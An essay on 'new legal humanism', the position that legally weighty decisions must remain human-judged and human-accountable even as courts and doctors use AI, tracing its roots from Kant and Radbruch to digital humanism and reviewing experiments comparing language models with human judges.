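# The "new legal humanism" and the rule that AI must stay under human judgment

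## What does "new legal humanism" mean?

New legal humanism is the view that law exists for human persons, and that AI must therefore stay under human judgment wherever a decision carries legal weight. On this view, a judge may let software search the case law and a doctor may let it read a scan, but each must still make the decision themselves and answer for it. The name covers several related positions with no founder or agreed text, and most people who hold one of them call it something else.

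The view makes two claims. The first is that a human must make the decision. Italian lawyers call this the *riserva umana* ("human reserve"); an English equivalent is *reservation of judgment*. The second, *retention of responsibility*, is that a human, or an organisation of humans, must answer for the decision. Writers often make both claims together. Maffei (2026), in *L’AI Act e il sistema giustizia*, accepts that AI can assist the courts, provided the decision remains a human act for which the judge, as a natural person, is solely responsible. Others stress one claim much more than the other. In a September 2026 speech, adapted in The Business Times as *The defining frontier of law today is human striving*, Singapore's senior minister of state for law distinguishes assistance from responsibility, saying that the human lawyer "remains answerable for what is filed, argued or advised". The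 speech also urges young lawyers to read cases and write arguments unaided, but mainly as training.

It matters which claim someone is making, because a person can be responsible for a decision without having exercised judgment in making it. Suppose a judge with forty tenancy disputes on her desk uses a system that drafts rulings, and she signs one draft unread. She is still responsible for the ruling. It bears her name, the losing tenant can appeal, and a disciplinary body can call her in if it turns out to be nonsense. But nobody weighed the tenant's evidence, and a rule that required only a responsible human would still be satisfied.

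Responsibility suffers too, if it means more than taking the blame. In an interview, Interris' *Prof. Pascuzzi*, the Italian judge and legal scholar Giovanni Pascuzzi says that accountability means being able to identify who must account for a decision, give reasons for it, check it and, where necessary, contest it. The judge in the example can take the blame, but if the tenant asks for her reasons, she can only read the draft aloud. Pascuzzi adds that human control is effective when the person in control has time, information and the power to depart from the machine's result, and that without these, review becomes mere ratification. These conditions look necessary but not sufficient, since a judge with enough time and the whole file can still sign without reading.

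Reservation of judgment can mean that *some* human must judge, or that the *authorised* human must. Judges were signing clerks' drafts long before language models existed. Signing a clerk's draft unread is a lapse, as it is with an AI draft, but at least the clerk, a person, has looked at the evidence, though the law appointed the judge to do so. The Council of Europe's draft guidelines on generative AI in courts list two separate principles: judicial authority belongs to the courts alone, and people must have effective access to a human judge. They add that the output of generative AI is never binding.

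Responsibility can also fall on someone who made no judgment. An Italian hospital as an institution examines no patients, but it is responsible for the negligence of the professionals who work in it, as Natale notes in *Il concetto di atto medico in relazione all’uso dell’IA in medicina*.

### Outputs, support and decisions

The EU's AI Act, in the definition Maffei quotes, lists four kinds of output that an AI system may generate: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Maffei cites another Italian commentator, C. De Robbio, who finds the whole definition too generic to use. De Cooman (2025), in *Commentaire du Règlement UE sur l’intelligence artificielle*, more usefully sorts legal software by decade. Expert systems in the 1980s used formal logic to deduce new facts from known ones. The "predictive justice" of the 2010s uses statistics to forecast a court's ruling. The generative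 systems of the 2020s create new content from existing data when a user asks for it.

The difference between predictive and generative systems matters a lot to a judge. A predictive system gives her a number or a label, such as a 70% chance that the claim succeeds, and she still has to find the reasons and write the ruling. A generative system gives her a draft ruling that includes the reasons. The problem of judges signing drafts they haven't read belongs to the 2020s because earlier predictive systems didn't produce a ruling to sign.

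Maffei describes a trial of generative AI at a judicial training seminar in Paris in February 2026. A working group gave several systems the facts of a cross-border maintenance case and asked them to apply the national law. The child lived with one parent, whose finances the prompt described, and spent alternate weekends and school holidays with the other, who lived in a different member state. Meanwhile, the magistrates argued the same case among themselves, then compared the results. Maffei calls the systems satisfactory at applying a rule to a case and thinks a machine draft can be a good starting point. She took part in the seminar but gives no scores, so this is an informed impression.

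The seminar exercise rehearsed *decision support*, in which AI informs a decision that a person then makes. An *automated decision* takes effect without a person having judged the case. The software may be identical in both. If a court sent the output of those same systems straight to the parents, it would be issuing automated decisions. By this test, the tenancy ruling that was signed unread is also an automated decision, though a given statute might treat the signature as enough to make it a human one. Many cases are less clear. Natale worries about a hybrid in which the machine does the predictive analysis and the doctor only validates the result. This is nominally decision support, but whether it is so in substance depends on what the doctor does when validating.

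The principle also depends on what makes a decision *professional*, because it is most demanding for decisions of that kind. A diagnosis or a judgment on disputed evidence takes specialised knowledge and discretion, meaning room to choose where the rules do not dictate the answer, whereas setting a standard parking fine has legal effects but takes no expertise. Natale describes the clinical decision as an exercise of judgment that combines science with experience and an assessment of the individual case, and for which mechanically applying protocols is not enough. The professional also has duties to the person affected. A doctor must explain, listen, and take the patient's history and values into account; a judge must be impartial and give reasons. Professionals are also personally accountable for their decisions. Natale quotes a 2009 definition from the European Union of Medical Specialists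 under which a licensed doctor is responsible for the medical act and must perform it, supervise it directly or prescribe it.

Reserving decisions to particular people is therefore an old practice, originally meant to exclude other people. Natale discusses a 2025 judgment in which a Rome court held that handing out dietary prescriptions without a medical licence could amount to unlawful practice of medicine. The usual justification for such rules is that unqualified people make dangerous mistakes. New legal humanism applies them to machines, some of which may come to make fewer mistakes than licensed professionals, so it cannot simply rely on the same justification.

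### Who uses the phrase

No text in English, Italian, Spanish or French seems to define "new legal humanism" as a position about AI. The exact phrase does appear in a cover endorsement for Ian Ward's *Justice, Humanity and the New World Order*, which credits him with a case for "a new legal humanism that judiciously balances sense and sensibility", but there it concerns law and literature. Ward had already argued in a 2000 lecture, published as *Universal Jurisprudence and the Case for Legal Humanism*, that a distinct legal humanism could resolve a crisis in legal theory, drawing on Wordsworth, Nietzsche and Eliot, among others. Stierstorfer's *The Revival of Legal Humanism* also uses the term for the old connection between law and the humanities, so an English-speaking lawyer may well associate the phrase with literature before AI.

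Italian usage is closest to the sense of the term used here. Cordiano (2025), in *Diritti e tutele nell'era dell'Intelligenza artificiale*, says that legal scholarship must reconcile the unstoppable advance of AI with the "principi irrinunciabili dell'umanesimo giuridico", the principles of legal humanism that cannot be given up. She does not list them, though she ends on dignity, solidarity and responsibility. Savona, in *Per un umanesimo giuridico*, uses the same term without reference to AI, to write about law's origins in human history. Italian authors more often use related expressions. Natale speaks of a *riserva di umanità* ("reserve of humanity"), the idea that decisions touching a person's dignity and suffering must stay within human responsibility. Breggia, in *Sprigionare l'umanità del diritto*, asks whether it is time to free the humanity of law. Faini (2025), in *Umanesimo digitale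 e sovranità regolatoria*, uses "digital humanism", the name of a wider movement that wants human values and needs to shape technology, and applies it to European and Italian regulation of AI. Punzi (2023), in *L'umanesimo digitale*, directly addresses the second claim, asking in his subtitle whether digital humanism is leading to a new principle of responsibility.

In Spanish the usual term is *humanismo tecnológico*. Llano Alonso defends it as a way to reconcile scientific progress with the values of the Enlightenment, and opposes it to both transhumanism and the formalist view of law as a system of norms. Lassalle Ruiz uses the same term in *Inteligencia artificial, sabiduría humana y justicia*, but his position is more resigned. He treats the replacement of human decisions as inevitable, especially in law, and wants to preserve a sphere in which people still decide authentically. He asks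 for less than Maffei, whose version of the *riserva umana* covers every final judicial decision.

French authors have mostly been concerned with issues other than AI. Collège de France's *The meaning and non-meaning of legal humanism* sets the term against globalisation, which opens markets but closes borders, and concludes that the "myth" of legal humanism looks like a mystification unless new legal processes give it content. Digital technology is one of several examples it uses. In a conversation in the Revue Européenne du Droit, the philosopher Olivier Abel interprets a colleague's appeal to make peace with the earth as a call for "a new humanism", also on a planetary scale. French judges use more institutional language when they discuss AI. The Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, had a working group examine possible uses of AI in light of the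 judge's office and respect for human rights.

"New legal humanism" is a convenient label, and citing it as an established doctrine claims more than the literature supports. The position it describes does exist, though, and several of these authors would recognise it, even if they call it something else.

### What the principle does not claim

Hardly anyone quoted above takes the principle to mean that lawyers and doctors should keep away from AI, though people sometimes hear it that way. Pascuzzi uses generative AI as a scholar and as a judge. The Singapore speech cites a survey in which 62% of legal professionals reported that AI saved them between 6% and 20% of their working week, and it encourages small firms to sign up for a government scheme to adopt AI. Martello, in *Tra algoritmo e coscienza*, borrows Umberto Eco's terms "apocalyptic" and "integrated" for jurists who reject AI on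 principle and jurists who hope it will spare them the effort of thinking, and he accuses both of laziness. Maffei compares the *riserva umana* to the rope with which Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can listen to the sirens safely.

The principle also does not depend on humans deciding more accurately than AI, though its defenders can give that impression. Cordiano writes that thought hesitates and doubts while AI never wavers, and Maffei fears that systems trained on past rulings will carry their biases into new ones and steer the judge. These may be good reasons for caution now, but they would no longer apply if the errors were fixed. *Trust Me* (2026), an essay on the ethics of the legal profession, avoids this problem by assuming that legal AI will certainly improve and asking what follows for lawyers then. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial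 Legal Intelligence*, explicitly separates accuracy from legitimacy. Judges and legislators now openly acknowledge using AI to draft opinions and shape statutes, and Avery calls the accuracy of such work an "easy" problem because one can at least imagine a solution. The "hard" problem is whether law that machines write or substantially shape can keep the legitimacy of law that humans make.

Avery also counts accountability among the easy problems. If that is right, one half of new legal humanism is much harder to establish than the other. Lawmakers can make someone accountable for a ruling by naming that person. Showing that a human must also judge the case, even when a machine would judge it better, requires an argument about what judging is for. The strict form of the principle includes this harder claim. Someone who would drop the human judge once machines made fewer errors holds a different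 but perfectly respectable view.

The principle requires more than that AI benefit people. Maffei lists "human-centred and trustworthy" AI among the AI Act's aims, alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and almost nobody objects to that. Suppose a welfare office's software pays every claimant the right amount on the right day, and no official ever looks at a file. The claimants benefit, but if the awards involve discretion, the office still violates reservation of judgment, and an adherent has to say what the claimants have lost. Calling a view "humanism" doesn't settle whether it includes the principle. thedotcultura's *Nuovi diritti nell'era digitale* reports on a group called European Digital Humanism, which also wants to put AI at the service of humanity. To that end, the group proposes a new European regulation giving AI agents a conditional legal recognition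 of their own.

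## Where does the idea come from?

New legal humanism has several sources and no single origin. The Renaissance lawyers whom historians call legal humanists were philologists with no theory about who should decide a case. Kant supplied the idea of dignity that most secular versions rely on. Twentieth-century writers added ways of asking what kind of person a law assumes and how a humane principle becomes enforceable. The rule that a machine may support a decision but not make it came last, from people writing about computers. Some links in this history are documented, because a later author cites an earlier one. Others are only resemblances, which are easy to find and therefore weak evidence of influence.

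### The Renaissance lawyers

In the sixth century the emperor Justinian had a commission cut up the writings of the classical Roman jurists and rearrange the pieces by topic. The result, the Digest, became the core of legal education in Europe after scholars in Bologna took it up around 1100. Medieval jurists read it, together with Justinian's collection of imperial edicts, as law for their own time. Bartolus, the most famous of them, used his commentary on an edict about the Holy Trinity to work out which Italian city's statutes should govern a stranger's contract, without much concern for what the edict's author had meant.

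The Renaissance humanists Guillaume Budé, Andrea Alciato and Jacques Cujas treated Roman law as something that particular people had written at a particular time and that later editors had altered. In 1508 Budé published notes on the Digest that used Roman history and literature to recover what its words had originally meant. Alciato, who was from Milan, taught a similar approach in Avignon and Bourges. A generation later, Cujas picked the fragments of single jurists such as Papinian out of Justinian's arrangement and tried to reassemble the books they came from. Their "humanism" refers to the *studia humanitatis*, the Renaissance syllabus of grammar, rhetoric, poetry, history and moral philosophy.

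This is very different from the ethical meaning. Cujas taught during the French wars of religion, and the story goes that when asked about the religious quarrel, he replied that it had nothing to do with the praetor's edict. French courts used judicial torture throughout his career, and a scholar could be an excellent legal humanist without objecting to it.

The Renaissance movement's influence on the AI debate is real but small, and mostly concerns how lawyers should be trained. Llano Alonso (2022), in *El Derecho ante el nuevo paradigma transhumanista de la era digital*, describes the *studia humanitatis* as the culture that has informed legal study since the medieval universities, and argues that lawyers who neglect law's human basis end up automated themselves. This tradition supports teaching lawyers to go back to the source instead of trusting the commentary, which is a good habit for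 anyone who checks a machine's draft, but it gives no reason why the machine could not issue the draft itself.

Llano Alonso also cites Hermogenian, a jurist of around the year 300, who wrote that all law exists for the sake of human beings. In the Digest, Hermogenian gives this as his reason for dealing with the status of persons first and other topics afterwards. The next extract, from Gaius, divides all human beings into free people and slaves. Cujas would presumably have wanted the two passages read together. They show that the idea of law as serving humans is old, and that a jurist could hold it without thinking that every human has a worth the law must respect.

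### Kant on dignity and price

The best-known secular statement of the idea of such worth is in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant imagines a "kingdom of ends", a community of rational beings living under laws that each of them could have made. He writes that everything in it has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if it is above all price and so has no equivalent. Morality has dignity, and so does humanity insofar as it is capable of morality, because a being that can give itself the moral law does not exist merely to serve someone else's purposes. Kant therefore holds that one must never treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end.

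People who cite Kant in defence of human judges tend to leave out his examples. He says that skill and diligence in work have a market price, while wit, lively imagination and humour have a "fancy price", the value of things that please us without meeting a need. Keeping promises and acting benevolently on principle have inner worth, which he calls dignity. A radiologist's skill at spotting tumours and a judge's ability to grasp a tenancy file quickly therefore have a price, which means that something equivalent can replace them. If a machine could do either task as well, Kant's distinction between price and dignity would not rule out using it instead.

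The dignity that matters most here is that of the patient and the tenant. An argument from their dignity to the need for a human decision-maker must also assume that deciding about people by machine treats them as mere means. That is plausible for a system that ranks prisoners by what they will cost the state, but less obvious for the faultless welfare software imagined earlier. New legal humanism takes its account of what is at stake from Kant, but it still needs an argument from elsewhere for the *riserva umana*.

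Kant influenced later law and legal philosophy. In the 1950s the German jurist Günter Dürig argued that the state violates human dignity when it degrades a person to an object, a mere means, a replaceable quantity. This "object formula" became a standard tool of German constitutional law, and its last phrase is very close to Kant's remark about equivalents. Llano Alonso relies on the Kantian idea of the human being as an end in itself. His colleague Pérez Luño (2023) also relies on it in *La Filosofía del Derecho y sus tareas*, where he objects to any model of progress that sets goals for people without regard to their own choices. Both use the rule about means and ends but not the passage on price, which would have caused them more difficulty.

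### Radbruch and the person a law assumes

Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher who had twice been a Social Democratic minister of justice, gave his inaugural lecture at Heidelberg in November 1926. Valentin Jeutner's English translation appeared as Radbruch (2020), *Law’s Image of the Human*. The lecture is mainly a history. Radbruch asks what kind of person lawmakers have in mind when they write rules, rather than what people are really like or how the law ought to treat them. He says lawmakers need some general type because nobody could fit a legal order to "the entire herbarium of strange plants that we call mankind".

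He looks for the type in a legal system's rights and duties. Lawmakers create a right where they expect people to want to do the desired thing, and they impose a duty where they expect people to be inclined against it. The pattern of rights and duties therefore shows what the lawmakers believed about human motives.

Medieval German law, on his account, granted rights in the expectation that their holders would use them dutifully. Guilds received monopolies because the honour of membership seemed enough to ensure good work, and for centuries it was. Feudal lords received powers on the same trust and made themselves rulers. After the Renaissance, the law's model of a person became the merchant who pursues his own interest. The absolutist state considered its subjects selfish but too immature to know what was good for them, so it prescribed even what would benefit them. Enlightenment lawmakers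 assumed that people were selfish and clever, and gave them freedom of contract as if everyone could use it. Civil procedure treated the parties like two chess players who needed no help from the judge.

By 1926 this clever egoist looked like a fiction. Usury laws and workplace safety rules protected people who could not protect themselves, and judges in some countries had begun to help the parties. Labour law, Radbruch's main example, recognised that employers and workers had unequal power, whereas the older private law had treated them only as equal persons making a contract. He called the new legal type the *Kollektivmensch*, a human being who is part of a society.

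Radbruch's most useful contribution to new legal humanism is his method of asking what kind of person lawmakers had in mind, because it applies to any rule about AI. Lawmakers who let a judge use drafting software provided she reviews the draft assume that she has the time to disagree with it and some inclination to do so. If they make the review a duty, then by Radbruch's reasoning they suspect that she would rather skip it. He also thought that the gap between the assumed person and the real one could become dangerous, and he blamed the collapse of the medieval Reich on an increasingly inaccurate picture of the individual. This is a thin explanation of the Reich's fall, and a contemporary already complained that his lecture was too broad, but the warning applies reasonably well to a rule written for a tireless reviewer.

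The lecture also makes some points that may be awkward for defenders of human judgment, including that lawmaking by humans is a recent idea. In early Germanic times, Radbruch says, people took law to be the wisdom of their ancestors and the will of the gods, and the first human legislators must have seemed sacrilegious. Even when the *Sachsenspiegel*, a German law book, was written in the Middle Ages, its author insisted that he had not invented its contents. Humans had made all this law, but its authority did not depend on anyone believing that they had. This complicates Avery's worry that law written by machines would lack the legitimacy of law made by people.

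Another is the *Kollektivmensch* himself. Radbruch says that society can revoke any right whose holders fail to use it dutifully, and that democracy has become less about human equality than about selecting a leader. Seven years later the Nazis dismissed him from his professorship. Jeutner argues convincingly that Radbruch brought in the community to do justice to real individuals, whereas the Nazis used it to override them. Still, law centred on the wrong image of the human being can protect people poorly.

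Jeutner relies mostly on Radbruch's later writings and on his contemporaries to portray him as a man who wanted law to serve people. At Radbruch's farewell in 1948, a student thanked him for teaching law with the human being at its centre, rather than as the "dead machinery" of norms. The student was describing a way of teaching statutes, not automated judging. The influences on Radbruch are documented, since he credits the jurist Georg Jellinek with the observation that every theory of the state starts from its own picture of Adam. Radbruch's influence on later writers is harder to find. Jeutner says that the lecture foreshadows the French jurist Alain Supiot, which is a claim of resemblance rather than influence, and Llano Alonso traces his own ideas to Roman jurists, Kant and Ortega without mentioning Radbruch.

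### Legal humanism revived

American scholars brought law and the humanities back together in the 1970s. James Boyd White's *The Legal Imagination* (1973) taught law students to read judgments as pieces of writing, in which a judge chooses how to describe the people involved. Martha Nussbaum went further, arguing in *Poetic Justice* (1995) that novels train a judge to imagine what a case is like for the person living through it. Her model judge, borrowed from Adam Smith, has the feelings of a concerned onlooker with no stake in the outcome, but she did not want those feelings to replace rules. Richard Posner, a federal judge and critic of the movement, answered in *Against Ethical Criticism* (1997) that immersion in literature does not make people morally better.

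Ian Ward's case for a legal humanism belongs to this movement, which contributes to the principle an account of what judging involves. If a judge has to imagine a tenant's life to weigh her evidence, then "a human must make the decision" requires more than a human signature. The account is open to Posner's doubt, since many judges have plainly decided cases without much imagination. The movement also has a documented link to the writing on AI. Llano Alonso cites Nussbaum and a recent handbook of law and humanities when he complains that law schools are cutting general legal culture in favour of employable skills. However, he cites Nussbaum's book about universities and does not use her account of judges.

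Mireille Delmas-Marty, a French scholar of comparative and international law, had less patience with appeals to humanism. According to the Collège de France summary of her lecture course, people repeat the humanist refrain so often that they weaken the work of making legal systems more humane. She instead wants new processes that would reconcile conflicting legal demands without imposing uniformity, an aim she calls "ordered pluralism".

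Her conversation with Abel shows more clearly what such a process looks like. *In the spiral of humanisms* (Abel and Delmas-Marty, 2021) discusses how the law might help societies survive unpredictable crises, with the pandemic as its main case. Delmas-Marty begins with the idea that the Earth forms an interdependent whole. This idea entered international law at the Rio summit in 1992, but by her account almost nobody noticed. She and others drafted a Declaration of Interdependence and presented it at the United Nations in 2005, where hardly anyone read it. They tried again in 2018 and nothing changed, so her own career offers good evidence that declarations achieve little.

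She next proposes turning interdependence into solidarity by agreeing on common objectives. She sees some progress here, from the eight vague Millennium Development Goals of 2000 to the seventeen more specific goals of 2015. But she argues that solidarity only works if someone can hold the most powerful actors legally responsible. For companies, that means turning voluntary "social responsibility" into binding law, and she points to a 2017 French statute that gives companies a duty of vigilance over their subsidiaries and subcontractors.

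Applied to AI, the same steps would lead from "humans must remain in control" to a statement of what control is supposed to achieve, and then to a duty that a court can enforce against a named party. That party might well be a hospital or a software company, since Delmas-Marty's powerful actors are states and multinationals. Her work therefore strengthens the case for retaining responsibility much more than the case for reserving judgment for humans.

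Lawyers can quote her on processes, but she might not have accepted the rest of new legal humanism. She is glad to see certain dogmas shaken, including the anthropocentrism that places man at the centre of the world. The humanism she and Abel want ties the fate of humans to that of other living things, and one strand of it holds that nobody can give a final definition of a human being.

### Technological humanism in Seville

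Llano Alonso, who teaches philosophy of law in Seville, applies his humanism directly to technology. He begins with transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. He calls its ideal *homo excelsior*, an all-powerful being ranked above today's fallible and suffering humans. He objects that technocrats take questions that concern everyone out of public debate, pass off their arguments as irrefutable science, and promise a world with no room for disability, old age or illness.

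He says that nothing should stop people from using technology to better their lives and natural capacities, provided that doing so does not turn individuals into instruments. He lists the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset among the thinkers who held that human beings can be improved, which is where transhumanists begin as well. He also draws on Ortega for his own position, and Valdivia Giménez's (2018) review of his book *Homo Excelsior* connects its proposal with Ortega's technological humanism. Ortega argued in the 1930s that humans use technology to adapt the world to themselves, but that they cannot rely on it to decide what sort of life to want. His disagreement with the transhumanists is therefore about who sets the goals and where the limits lie.

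Llano Alonso extends this idea to law through what he calls the dehumanisation of law, after Ortega's 1925 essay on modern art. He blames narrow legal education, neglect of the human side of the subject, and fascination with AI in the legal market. Firms split a lawyer's work into tasks and pass them to software, paralegals or cheaper offices abroad. The Romans defined law as the art of the good and the fair, and he fears that an art of the useful and the mechanical is replacing it. He is hostile to legal formalism because, if law were only a closed system of norms, a machine that applied them correctly would be doing everything a jurist does.

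The dispute over human enhancement settles very little about the use of AI in court, since one can oppose genetic enhancement and welcome automated judges, or the reverse. Pérez Luño does more to connect the two issues. He first distinguishes transhumanists, who want to improve the human species, from posthumanists, who want to replace it, and criticizes only the posthumanists. Llano Alonso treats posthumanism as the radical wing of a single movement, so some of his criticisms of transhumanism would apply only to posthumanists under his colleague's definitions.

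Pérez Luño then divides intelligence into three kinds. Theoretical intelligence represents the world and draws logical conclusions; instrumental intelligence finds effective means to a given end; practical intelligence judges values and chooses ends. He accepts that computers already surpass people at deduction and that humans are no longer the only ones who can learn. But practical intelligence involves conscience, which he thinks AI does not have and cannot take over, so legal philosophy must act as AI's conscience. He adds that political responsibility would disappear if governments let AI supply the supposedly correct answer to every public question.

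This is the closest the Seville authors come to arguing that judgment should be reserved for humans, because deciding a hard case usually involves choosing between values. The weak point is the claim that AI cannot take over practical intelligence. Pérez Luño says that people choose ends through their biology and psychology, as shaped by social and cultural experience. That describes how humans choose ends, but he says little about the separate question of whether anything else could.

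Castagnedi Ramírez (2024), reviewing Llano Alonso's later book *Homo Ex Machina*, presents technological humanism as a new current in legal philosophy. That may be right, but the reviewer, Llano Alonso and Pérez Luño all work at the same university. Laukyte, who reviewed both books from Barcelona, is more cautious and hopes they are the start of a series. The influence is easy to document within Seville, since Llano Alonso and Pérez Luño cite each other.

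### Digital humanism and responsibility

The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism is a plainer statement of the principle. A group made up largely of computer scientists rather than lawyers wrote it in Vienna in 2019, at a meeting initiated by the informatics professor Hannes Werthner. Much of it concerns privacy, education and the power of technology monopolies, but one of its principles keeps both judgment and responsibility with humans. Under that principle, humans must go on making the decisions that could affect individual or collective human rights, those who decide must be accountable, and automated systems should support human decision-making without replacing it.

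The signatories assert the principle without arguing for it, as is usual in a manifesto. They apply it to any decision that could affect human rights, whatever the status of the person who makes it. It covers a benefits clerk who cuts off someone's income as clearly as it covers a judge, but it probably does not cover a doctor's choice between two equally good antibiotics. Llano Alonso's technological humanism cannot have begun with the manifesto, because he published *Homo Excelsior* the year before. His 2022 article does not cite the manifesto, and the two look like parallel responses to the same technology.

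Antonio Punzi asks whether digital humanism is leading to a new principle of responsibility. The phrase recalls *Il principio responsabilità*, the Italian title of a book that the philosopher Hans Jonas published in German in 1979. Jonas argued that because modern technology lets people do harm far away and far into the future, they owe something to those who are not yet born. In Abel and Delmas-Marty's conversation, Abel quotes Paul Ricœur's similar point that unprecedented power brings unprecedented responsibility.

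Responsibility in this sense falls on whoever builds or buys a system, before anyone has used it on a case. Maffei makes the judge solely responsible for a ruling, but her main concern is who answers for it afterwards. A court could meet her demand in every case and still have bought a system that nobody should have given to a judge. If digital humanism adds anything to the older idea of accountability, it is probably this earlier duty on builders and buyers.

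### Religious grounds

The most prominent recent text in this family is a religious one, the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII promulgated *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on industrial workers with which modern Catholic social teaching begins. Days after his election in 2025, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, and that the Church now faced another industrial revolution in the form of AI.

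Secular authors writing in 2022 or 2023 cannot have drawn on a 2026 encyclical, though Catholic teaching had been moving towards the same principle for some time. At the G7 summit in June 2024, Pope Francis discussed software that helps judges decide whether to grant prisoners home confinement, and said that human dignity depends on keeping proper human control over the choices such programs make. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, says that of humans and machines, only humans are true moral agents, and holds people ultimately responsible for the decisions they make with AI.

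Catholic and secular authors can agree on almost all of the rule while giving different reasons for it. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God created them in his image, whereas Kant derives it from the capacity for morality. In practice, authors mix the two vocabularies. Llano Alonso defends the "sacredness" of the human being in the same sentences where he appeals to Kant. The historian Samuel Moyn argues in *Christian Human Rights* (2015) that Christian thinkers did much to bring dignity into the constitutions and declarations of the 1930s and 1940s.

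The different grounds for dignity would matter if machines became much more capable. Kant wrote about rational beings in general, of whom humans are the example we know. If a machine could grasp the moral law and act on it, a consistent Kantian would have to grant it dignity and could no longer bar it from judging merely because it was not human. A Catholic who derives dignity from creation in God's image would not face this problem, since no capability would mean that a machine had been created in God's image. But that reason binds only those who share the belief, and a judge in a secular state could not offer it to a litigant who asks why a person must hear the case.

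## Why should a human judge if a machine could decide as well?

The strict form of new legal humanism needs a reason to keep human judges even if a machine always ruled as the best available judge would. Many of its defenders mix such reasons with predictions that a machine would get cases wrong, for example because it invents precedents or doesn't grasp what an eviction does to a family.

### Calculating and judging

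Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was appalled that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguishes deciding, a calculation that can in principle be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgment. He reports that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer and answered "nothing", and he calls the question itself a "monstrous obscenity".

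His book contains two arguments against computer judges. One goes roughly like this:

1. Judging another person's case draws on what people learn from having a body, growing up among others and facing loss.
2. A computer has no such life, and nobody can put all of this knowledge into a program.
3. So a computer cannot judge a person's case, however well it calculates.

The second premise was more convincing in 1976, when programmers had to write down most of what a program was supposed to know. Language models learn from vast amounts of text by people who had bodies and suffered losses, and they pick up a great deal that nobody set out to tell them. McCarthy, reviewing the book, stood by his question provided it said "eventually tell". The models may still lack something, but that should lead to some bad rulings. If it never does, this argument gives no reason to keep a human judge.

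Benjamin Alarie, a Toronto law professor who also runs a legal AI company, has seen objections of this kind become dated. In an interview for the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From legal scarcity to legal abundance*, he recalls the emotional response to his 2016 prediction that computers would soon forecast legal outcomes well. Many critics said it was impossible, but he says ChatGPT "made so many of the criticisms seem quaint". He has a product to sell, but he is right that the critics were making empirical claims. More careful critics now limit their claims to current models. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) disputes the view of some scholars that language models are already "good enough" to help judges interpret contracts and statutes, and argues that they are not fit to do so *yet*. Measurement can settle that dispute, and the answer may be different next year.

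Weizenbaum also argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks even if computers could perform them, including any human function that involves respect, understanding and love between persons. This supports the *riserva umana* only if judging is such a function, which is plausible for a custody hearing but much less so for a dispute between two insurers over a dented van. One also has to explain why replacing a human judge would be wrong. Weizenbaum mostly relies on the reader sharing his revulsion, though later writers have tried to say more.

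### Posner's experiments

The best-known evidence on how machines and judges currently compare comes from Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, who tested language models on cases that other researchers had already given to real judges.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had 31 US federal judges decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant and whether the file portrayed him sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two portrayals. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never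 mentioned what the defendant was like. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports the same experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools, who followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic portrait.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students' decisions, the model's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy. The researchers tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, with little success. They conclude that it is a "formalist" judge, one that applies the rules and disregards everything else.

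Their follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a duller case, taken from an experiment in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024). In the original experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a claim arising from a car accident. Each judge sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota and had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, which determined whether damages were capped. Wyoming has a fairly rigid rule for this choice and South Dakota a looser standard. The researchers also varied whether the file made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic.

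Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. According to a 2021 version of the paper, many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, reached the legally correct answer in every condition. Posner and Saran define an error as a departure from the law, but concede that a judge who applies a loose standard may be using the discretion it gives her.

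The common summary that judges have sympathy and machines don't rests heavily on the 31 judges in the war crimes case, where a few different votes would have changed the gap considerably. The car accident experiment had twice as many judges and found no sympathy effect. Models also aren't reliably free of human biases. In a study described in NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They were more consistent than human jurors and slower to convict, but showed the same psychological biases.

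### Why both sides cite the same result

A Washington Post columnist, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, writes that the finding about GPT-4o and human judges shows either the "manifest fallibility" of the humans or their "superior wisdom". Readers will choose between these according to what they already think judges are for. If a judge's job is to apply the law that others have made, the machine succeeded and the humans failed. If the job includes softening the law where it fits a case badly, the machine did only the easier part. Posner and Saran write that whether GPT-4o is the better or the worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions that have stumped legal philosophers for centuries.

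Posner leans towards human judges. In an April 2026 lecture reported by UChicago News, he pointed out that law students are formalists too, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. The comparison is a weaker argument against machine judges than it sounds, because people have many reasons for not wanting students as judges, and following precedent too faithfully is rarely one of them.

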